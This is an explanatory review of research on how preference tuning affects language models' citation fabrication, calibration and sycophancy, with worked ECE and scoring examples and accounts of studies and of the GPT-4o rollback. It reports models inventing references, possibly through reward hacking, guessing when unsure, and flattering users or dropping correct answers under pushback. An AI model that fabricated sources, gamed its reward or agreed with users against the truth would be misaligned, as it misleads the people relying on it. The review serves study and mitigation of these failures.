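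To test whether a careless rater would encourage this, Naboulsi trained a scoring model only on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It gave the tuned models' output a higher score 86% of the time, mostly because that output contained more citations. The result shows what a rater who counted sources without checking them would reward, but no people rated the output, so it doesn't show how often real raters do this.

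Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that tuning would increase fabrication most where fabrication was most tempting. It did not, which counts against the reward explanation. Tuned models may also invent references because they have learned to do what a prompt asks, even when they can't do it properly. Naboulsi calls reward hacking possible but unproven, since settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

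## Testing whether confidence still tracks accuracy

Persuasive wrong answers would do less harm if the model's confidence in them were low. A user, or a program that filters its output, could then accept the confident answers and check the rest. Whether this works after tuning depends partly on how one measures confidence.

### Three signals of confidence

Assigned probability comes from the probabilities a language model computes for every token it could write next. Anyone with access to these numbers can see how strongly the model favoured its answer. For answers of several tokens, Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give the square root of 0.36, or 0.6.

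The average probability a model assigns to its answer depends on the wording as well as the fact. A model that answers in full sentences can phrase the same fact in many ways, which lowers the average. In one Mistral model, supervised fine-tuning made answers longer, and the number of wrong answers with a probability of at least 95% fell from 186 to 13. But at a threshold of 80%, the fine-tuned model had more wrong answers than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

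Stated confidence is a number in the answer, such as "I am 90% sure". The model generates this number like any other text, so it may not match the probability the model assigns to the answer. Hedging is the use of words such as "probably", and its extreme form is abstention, or declining to answer. The earlier experiments with crowdworkers suggest that raters dislike both hedging and abstention.

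The probability a model assigns to an answer can disagree with the confidence it expresses in words. Huang and colleagues took questions that tuned models had answered wrongly while giving their answers a probability of at least 95%, and told the models to write "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. The instruction removed 75% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-8B but only 5% from Llama 3.1. It also removed about a third of Qwen3-8B's right answers, so that model's admissions of doubt were not very selective.

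### How to calculate calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. An invented model that answers 100 questions might produce these results:

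| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points | 12.5 |

The contributions add up to 19 points, or 0.19. The model is overconfident in every bin, so the total equals the difference between its average confidence (81%) and its accuracy (62%).

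A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. If a model that is right 62% of the time gave every answer 62% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check. Testers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

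Calibration error can also fall when confidence stays the same. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% has an error of 0.30 if it is right 60% of the time, and 0.15 if further training raises its accuracy to 75%.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early sign that tuning can damage calibration. Its plots, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compare the probability that the model assigned to options A to D with how often those options were right. The two matched well before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

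Kalai and colleagues explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Training penalizes a base model for giving a low probability to text that occurs. If slightly raising or lowering all the model's high probabilities would reduce this penalty, training would make that adjustment, so a well-trained base model should have no such correction left to make.

Reinforcement learning has a different goal, and it can distort probabilities even when the feedback is accurate. Suppose that on some kind of question, a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A is right 60% of the time. The reward for A is one point higher than for B, and the penalty on drift from the base model has a weight of 0.5. In the exact solution, training multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 92%. A is still right only 60% of the time. Choosing A is sensible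 if the model has to answer, but the probability no longer shows how likely A is to be right. This effect doesn't depend on raters preferring confident answers, though such a preference could add to it.

The GPT-4 plots can't show how much of the change came from human ratings, because the model's tuning also included rule-based rewards. They also cover only the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers, not how confident its written answers sound to users.

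### Reward models favour high stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the stated confidence of two public models with that of the supervised fine-tuned versions they came from. One model had been further trained with PPO and the other with DPO. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering each common-sense question. The fine-tuned versions gave a range of scores, while the scores of the PPO and DPO models clustered near the top. Because both versions had been through supervised fine-tuning, the difference comes mainly from preference training.

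To find a cause, Leng and colleagues tested reward models on a public collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. They added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even if the answer was a rejected one. When the rejected answer had the high score and the preferred answer had the low one, the reward models rated the rejected answer higher much more often than they did without confidence scores.

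This test didn't involve human raters, so it doesn't show that people share the reward models' bias toward high stated confidence. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely contain stated confidence scores. The reward models may therefore have extended a preference they learned from something else, such as assertive wording. Whatever the cause, training with these reward models rewards the language model for claiming more confidence.

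The effect on calibration error was less consistent. Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO made calibration worse, but their results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 mostly show the opposite. They used six sets of questions, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Calibration error fell after PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine.

On school mathematics with reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% after PPO, and calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every level, adding accuracy and calibration error gives its average stated confidence, which was 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. Calibration error fell because the model got more answers right, while its stated confidence stayed close to 100%. With Mistral 7B, the changes were mostly small and went in both directions. The experiments therefore support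 the claim that preference training raises stated confidence more strongly than they support the claim that it always increases calibration error.

### Rewarding confidence only in better answers

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of removing the bias during PPO. One retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached. The reward model learns to score a preferred answer higher when its stated confidence is high, and a rejected answer higher when its stated confidence is low. This method uses existing preference pairs, so it needs no new labels.

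The other method leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains, and compares this score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of earlier scores. With $s$ for the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 when it states 20%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 20%. High confidence therefore increases the reward only when the answer scores above the running average.

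The table shows the results for Llama 3 on common-sense questions answered without reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Standard PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with a retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO with adjusted scores | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Both methods lowered calibration error without reducing accuracy, but neither made confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model mostly learned to report lower confidence overall. On school mathematics without reasoning, where accuracy was only 10% to 12%, calibration error stayed at 0.80 or higher with both methods.

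On school mathematics with reasoning, a version for DPO also raised the AUROC of a Mistral model from 0.53 to 0.72 and reduced its calibration error from 0.418 to 0.189. Part of the gain came from training on more preference pairs. A control that used the additional pairs without confidence scores reached an AUROC of 0.60 and an error of 0.346.

These methods teach the model to be confident when the reward model scores an answer highly, without checking whether the answer is correct. This helps only to the extent that the reward model gives correct answers higher scores. If it gives a persuasive wrong answer a high score, the adjustment rewards high confidence in that answer. Rewards based on correctness avoid this problem where a trusted answer exists.

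### Wrong answers with at least 95% probability

In the preprint *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues measured confidence by assigned probability and counted the wrong answers that a confidence filter would let through. They used the same five pairs of models and 22,267 questions as in their accuracy comparison. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Wrong at ≥95%, base | Wrong at ≥95%, tuned | Error rate at ≥95%, base | Error rate at ≥95%, tuned |
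|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Tuning multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. The tuned models gave more answers with high probability, including more right ones, so some increase was likely. But the error rate among those answers also rose. If a filter accepted every answer with a probability of at least 95%, about one in 25 to 40 accepted answers would be wrong for the base models, and one in four to nine for the tuned models. Calibration error rose from 0.02–0.10 to 0.26–0.40.

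Two people checked 500 of the tuned models' confident errors and judged 493 to be false statements, so faulty text matching or abstentions can't explain the increase. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question, 68% of the confident errors persisted, so asking again wouldn't expose most of them.

The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the preprint's tables give different figures. The first main table gives 97 confident errors for the Mistral-7B base model and 1,366 for the tuned version, while the second gives 63 and 1,630. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in one table and 10-fold in the other. An appendix that matches the second table shows tuned models as more accurate than their base versions, whereas the first table shows them as less accurate. This casts doubt on the loss of accuracy that Huang and colleagues report elsewhere. The increase in confident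 errors is better supported. Even in the appendix, Mistral-7B's error rate among answers with at least 95% probability rises from 1% to 15% after tuning.

Different prompts explain some of the increase. Without the chat format, the tuned models still made about 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. But the prompts still differed, since according to the appendix the base models saw two solved examples first and the tuned models saw none.

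### Which training stage raises confidence

These five comparisons also measure the combined effect of all tuning stages, and only in models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters. To separate the stages, Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage. Its answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so longer answers can't explain the results.

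| Stage completed | Wrong at ≥95% | Error rate at ≥95% |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors increased at every training stage, including the last, where automatic checks replaced preference judgments. Raters' preference for confident answers therefore can't fully explain the increase. Reinforcement learning can concentrate probability on one answer whether a person or a program supplies the reward.

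The researchers' own DPO runs mostly used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rather than a person judged the answers. They repeated the test with 3,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, which Li and colleagues also used. The starting model, the tuned Mistral-7B, made 1,615 confident errors in this set-up. One pass through the UltraFeedback pairs raised the number to 1,630, and one pass through the human pairs raised it to 1,718.

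This is the closest the preprint comes to isolating the effect of human ratings. The increase of about 6% is small compared with the tenfold or greater difference between base and tuned models. But the starting model had already been tuned, and 3,000 pairs is a small number, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from human ratings in full-scale training.

Stronger optimization pressure also increased confident errors. With UltraFeedback, reducing $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.05, which weakens DPO's penalty on drift from the reference model, raised the number of confident errors from 1,595 to 1,701.

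### A limit on the preference margin

Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the DPO loss. Let $\Delta$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO formula, which measures how far training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. Training pushes $\Delta$ upwards in proportion to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which falls from 0.5 when $\Delta$ is 0 to 0.018 when $\Delta$ is 4 but never reaches zero. If the model doesn't know the fact that separates two answers, continued training can therefore make it more confident without giving it better grounds for confidence.

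Their remedy stops the push once $\Delta$ reaches a ceiling:

$$M = 3.8\, e^{-H/\ln V}$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's probabilities for the first token of an answer, which measures how widely they are spread. The ceiling is 3.8 if the starting model gives one token all the probability, and falls to 1.4 if it gives every token the same probability. Preferences can therefore change the model less when its starting probabilities are more spread out.

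With Mistral-7B, the remedy helped more when training lasted longer. After one pass through the preference pairs, it reduced confident errors by 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes, confident errors had risen to 2,409 with standard DPO but were 35.3% lower, at 1,559, with the remedy. Accuracy stayed at 47.6% with the remedy but fell to 43.8% with standard DPO.

The larger reduction comes mostly from avoiding damage during unusually long training. With the remedy, the model made about as many confident errors as it had before DPO, still far more than the base model. Its calibration error also rose, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, though standard DPO reached 0.410. A ceiling on preference training can slow the growth of overconfidence, but in these tests it didn't reverse the overconfidence caused by earlier tuning.

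### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues propose a cause other than human ratings for models guessing when they are unsure. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. Developers want high scores, so they have a reason to train and select models that guess.

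The researchers examined ten widely used tests, and nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its criteria suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is $t$, a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

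$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model does better to abstain.

Under this scoring, the model in the earlier 100-question example can score worse after going from 50 right and 20 wrong answers to 55 right and 43 wrong, even though it got more answers right.

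| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 55 |
| 50% | 1 | 30 | 12 |
| 75% | 3 | −10 | −74 |
| 90% | 9 | −130 | −332 |

The model scores better after training only if the threshold is below about 18%. This assumes that the model gives the same answers whatever the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold so that a model can change its behaviour and developers can agree on the grading even if the chosen number is somewhat arbitrary.

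### How far this competes with the human-feedback account

In both accounts, training discourages abstention, but for different reasons. In the human-feedback account, raters prefer a confident answer or fail to notice that it is wrong. Under right-or-wrong grading, even a grader that catches every error can encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. Better raters would therefore reduce persuasive errors without removing the incentive to guess. Confident errors rose during Tülu 3's training on verifiable rewards, which fits the grading explanation, although that experiment didn't vary how the checks scored an abstention.

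Kalai and colleagues also argue that many hallucinations originate before tuning. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. They say RLHF and DPO reduce some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This is consistent with InstructGPT's improvement on TruthfulQA when the prompt included example questions.

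Right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for answering instead of abstaining, but not for claiming 95% confidence instead of 60%, since the score is the same. The bias that Leng and colleagues found in reward models does favor higher stated confidence. Both accounts of overconfidence can therefore be right, with grading mainly affecting whether a model answers and preference training affecting how confident it claims to be.

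The grading account also has less direct evidence behind it. The proof shows what a model that maximizes its test score should do, and the survey of ten tests shows that this incentive is common. Neither measures how much test scores influence the training of real models. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing how often each version guesses. Threshold scoring works well only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. When the tuned Mistral-7B gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, it was right about 75% of the time. If it used that probability to decide when to answer at a 90% threshold, it would lose an average of about 1.5 points on each of those answers.

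*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a survey by Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), links the two accounts by arguing that binary grading leads to reward hacking and overconfidence in RLHF. It also claims that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, because for any list of models one can construct a question that each of them gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is not inevitable, because a system that looked up a fixed set of answers, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The disagreement is largely about whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. The survey's proof counts any output that differs from the correct one, which would include that reply, while Kalai and colleagues treat it as valid.

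## Testing whether the model agrees with users who are wrong

People often say what they already believe when they ask a question. To test for sycophancy, researchers ask a model the same question with and without the user's view and compare the answers.

### The test procedure

A tester first asks a neutral question, such as when an iron bridge opened, and checks the answer against an archive. In a new conversation, the tester asks again but adds a wrong belief: "I think it was 1878, but I'm not sure." In a third conversation, the tester asks neutrally, gets the correct answer and challenges it: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The tester then counts how many correct answers became wrong.

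Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when they are asked neutrally. When the user suggests a wrong answer, the model switches to it on 21 of those 70 questions, a sycophancy rate of 30%. On eight other questions, the model gives the user's wrong answer, but it also gave that answer when asked neutrally. Those eight cases show ignorance, and a test without the neutral question would count all 29 as agreement with the user. A model's answers can also vary between attempts, so a careful tester repeats the neutral question to see how many answers change without the user's suggestion.

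The challenge needs a control too, because a model that readily changes its answers will also correct some of its mistakes. If it changes 21 of its 70 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 12 of its 30 wrong answers, accuracy falls only from 70% to 61%. SycEval, a test published in 2025, counts the two kinds of change separately, as regressive and progressive sycophancy.

Changing an answer can also be reasonable, since a user's doubt is evidence. Suppose users challenge 20% of a model's wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, a challenge divides the odds that the answer is right by four. If the model gave its answer a 90% chance of being right, it should lower that to 69% and keep the answer. If it started at 60%, it should drop to 27% and reconsider. In a test, the challenge comes whether or not the answer is right, so it carries no information, but the model can't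 detect this. Sycophancy is the better explanation when the model gives up an answer it rated as very likely right and the user offered no evidence beyond the challenge itself.

### Five assistants from 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran four tests of this kind at Anthropic. They tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, all trained using human feedback.

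| Test | What the user did | What the assistants did |
|---|---|---|
| Biased feedback | Claimed to like, dislike or have written a poem, argument or mathematical solution | Praised the text more if the user liked it or had written it, and less if the user disliked it |
| Challenge | Said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
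| Suggested answer | Suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure | Lost accuracy, by up to 27% for Llama 2; GPT-4 was the least affected |
| Repeated mistake | Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the wrong name without correcting it |

The poem test controls best for ignorance, because the researchers used only poems whose authors the assistants could name. Claude 2, for example, identified John Donne as the author of "Song" but credited it to Sylvia Plath when the user did. In the challenge test, assistants abandoned correct answers even after stating high confidence in them. This makes it less likely that they were updating reasonably, though stated confidence is a poor guide to what a model knows.

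Developers have since replaced all five assistants, so these percentages describe past systems. The tests also can't show that human ratings caused the behaviour, because the assistants shared other training stages. To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined the ratings.

### Whether raters favour agreement

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset, using GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 traits. A regression on those comparisons correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

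Sharma and colleagues (ICLR 2024) ranked traits by how well they predicted which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs came first, followed in order by being authoritative, empathetic, relevant and truthful. No trait changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. When the researchers varied the analysis, matching the user's beliefs stayed among the strongest predictors but wasn't always the strongest. A six-point advantage is small, but strong optimization can amplify it.

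This analysis doesn't separate agreement with a false belief from agreement with a true one, which raters should reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separates them. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of the 299 examples checked.

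The researchers applied the grader to three sets of human preferences: Anthropic's dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of answers rated by annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer endorsed the user's claim more strongly than the rejected answer did, minus how often it endorsed the claim less strongly.

| Type of claim | Anthropic dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
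|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often endorsed the claim equally. Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims, which weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, where it was least appropriate. They were judging answers to their own prompts, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to prompts they wrote. The support is weak, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions to raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding agreement with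 valid claims might still teach a model to agree in general.

### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested the choice between agreeing with a user and telling the truth, using 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One reply corrected the user without giving reasons, another corrected the user and explained the error, and a third agreed persuasively. For the persuasive reply, the researchers generated 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

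The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. The falsehood had an advantage in this comparison because the bare correction was far less developed. The reward model usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood. But for the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time.

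Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each falsehood with the explained correction. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so agreement didn't flatter them, and their choices mostly show how well they could recognise a falsehood.

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers followed users' suggestions and repeated their mistakes less often than before. They were still more sycophantic than those the same reward model chose when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to its input. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. It was already sycophantic when that stage began,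 so earlier training had probably contributed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback may have made ChatGPT more sycophantic in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the product's models. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it wrote that this feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also believed that this and other changes to the training had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

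Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's test with users relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it measured much the same approval that training had rewarded. The testers' doubts were the closest thing the company had to an independent measure.

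The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

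OpenAI called its later, more detailed explanation an "early assessment". It didn't report an experiment that removed only the new reward, so the size of that reward's effect is unknown. It also wrote that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

Users' clicks also differ from trained raters' labels. A rater follows instructions and usually compares two answers to someone else's question. A user chooses whether to click, usually reacts to a single answer, and may be asking about a quarrel or a plan they care about. The case is therefore better evidence about the risk of rewarding users' approval than about the labels in a typical preference dataset.

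### How people rate answers that take their side

We can't tell from clicks alone how the same users would have reacted to a less agreeable model. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned people to different answers and compared their reactions. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to justify the person's actions and the other to condemn them.

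People who talked to the justifying model rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, or about 9%. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. Ratings for the justifying model were 0.64 points higher in one experiment and 0.90 points higher in the other. Participants also trusted the justifying model more and were more willing to use it again. Yet it left them more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

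The participants didn't seem to notice the bias. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint) reports that 7% of the written comments on the justifying model described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the condemning model.

These ratings suggest that training on users' approval would reward validation, but the researchers didn't train a model on them. The experiments also lacked a neutral reply for comparison. In the live conversations, the conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers instructed the condemning model to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have rated it lower for unfair criticism rather than for honesty.

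The paper's most quoted figure is that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate averaged 48 points higher. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be wrong, the models' rate was 51% and the human rate was zero by definition, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. On statements describing harmful actions, the models' rate was 47%, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

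If this reading is right, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice questions, whereas a relative increase of 48% would mean only 58%. Both percentages exclude replies that didn't explicitly take a side, which typically leaves about 885 of each model's 3,027 replies. When Cheng and colleagues calculated explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, two of the models endorsed users' actions less often than people did.

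### When sycophancy appears in training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the role of preference training by comparing checkpoints from three open models. One test used SycEval's method on 500 mathematics questions and 500 medical ones. After the model answered, it received four increasingly forceful rebuttals: a simple objection, an appeal to authority, an argument and a citation. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

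| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training lowered the rate in two models and raised it slightly in the third. The absolute rates need careful interpretation. An argument or citation looks like new evidence, so a small model that can't detect the flaw in it may have changed its answer for a sensible reason.

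The researchers also measured agreement with users' opinions, where 50% is neutral, and social sycophancy, such as validating the user or avoiding direct guidance. Social sycophancy rose most during supervised fine-tuning, for example from 41.2% to 76.6% in SmolLM3. Preference training raised Tülu 3's agreement with opinions by 7.2 points, the largest increase it caused in any test. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose by 2.2 points during preference training and by 11.7 during the final stage, which used verifiable rewards. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

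Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and their results support that for these three models. But the models learned from preferences through DPO or a related method, so the study doesn't test RLHF with a separate reward model. The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training, and a longer preference stage might have had a larger effect.

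The training data don't fully rule out the preferences as a cause either. The researchers identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. The four datasets that activated it most were all from supervised fine-tuning. Within the preference pairs, however, preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones in all three models. Many of the supervised fine-tuning examples were also written by other AI models that had been through preference training, so human ratings may have influenced those examples indirectly.

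### Warm personas and AI judges

Training a model to be friendly can also make it more sycophantic, even when developers don't use ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to adopt a warmer persona. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of recent research and developers' documents, reports that the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes have consequences. The warmer models also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard tests didn't fall, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change.

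This experiment changed the persona directly, so it doesn't show for certain how training on ratings affects accuracy. It does suggest one way such training could reduce it. Raters in Anthropic's dataset favoured empathetic answers, so a model that learned from their ratings could become warmer and therefore less accurate, even if no rater preferred a false statement.

AI judges can create a similar problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had judges grade answers by criteria based on values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They picked 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, then used the criteria to train a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. After 1,000 steps, models trained with criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than models trained with criteria that played them down. Randomly chosen values had effects in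 both directions. Replacing human raters with a model doesn't remove the risk, though the effect in this experiment was modest even with values chosen to produce it.

### Figures for current models

Developers now publish some sycophancy scores of their own. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, averaged 1.60 in an automated audit on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for its predecessor, Opus 5. Each average comes from about 4,000 automated investigations, which looked for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology. The scores don't measure how often users encounter these behaviors, so they can't be compared with the rates from 2023.

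Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models from different developers. Rankings also depend on the test. Researchers tested ten models in medical conversations where the user pushed back harder and harder, and the resulting ranking differed from SycEval's.

Context also affects how often models agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 prompts containing invalid, contested or unverifiable claims, with or without information about the user. Placing a matching user profile directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality and views also raised it, even when that person wasn't the current user. Long analytical text lowered it slightly. Testing a model in an empty conversation can therefore underestimate how often it agrees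 with a user when it has their profile or past conversations.

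## Changing the feedback so that it rewards correct answers

A developer who wants feedback to favour correct answers can help raters find errors, correct the preference labels, change what earns a reward, or replace ratings with automatic checks or written rules. Helping raters leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

### Giving raters evidence

Raters miss many factual errors, partly because checking takes time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI help makes raters more accurate (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They asked crowdworkers, who could search the web, to judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, and compared the verdicts with labels from high-quality raters.

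The researchers also built an AI rater that splits a sentence into claims, searches for evidence, quotes it and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict becomes its answer, and the share of valid runs that agree with that verdict becomes its confidence. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% on average for individual crowdworkers and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

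People still did better than the AI rater when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

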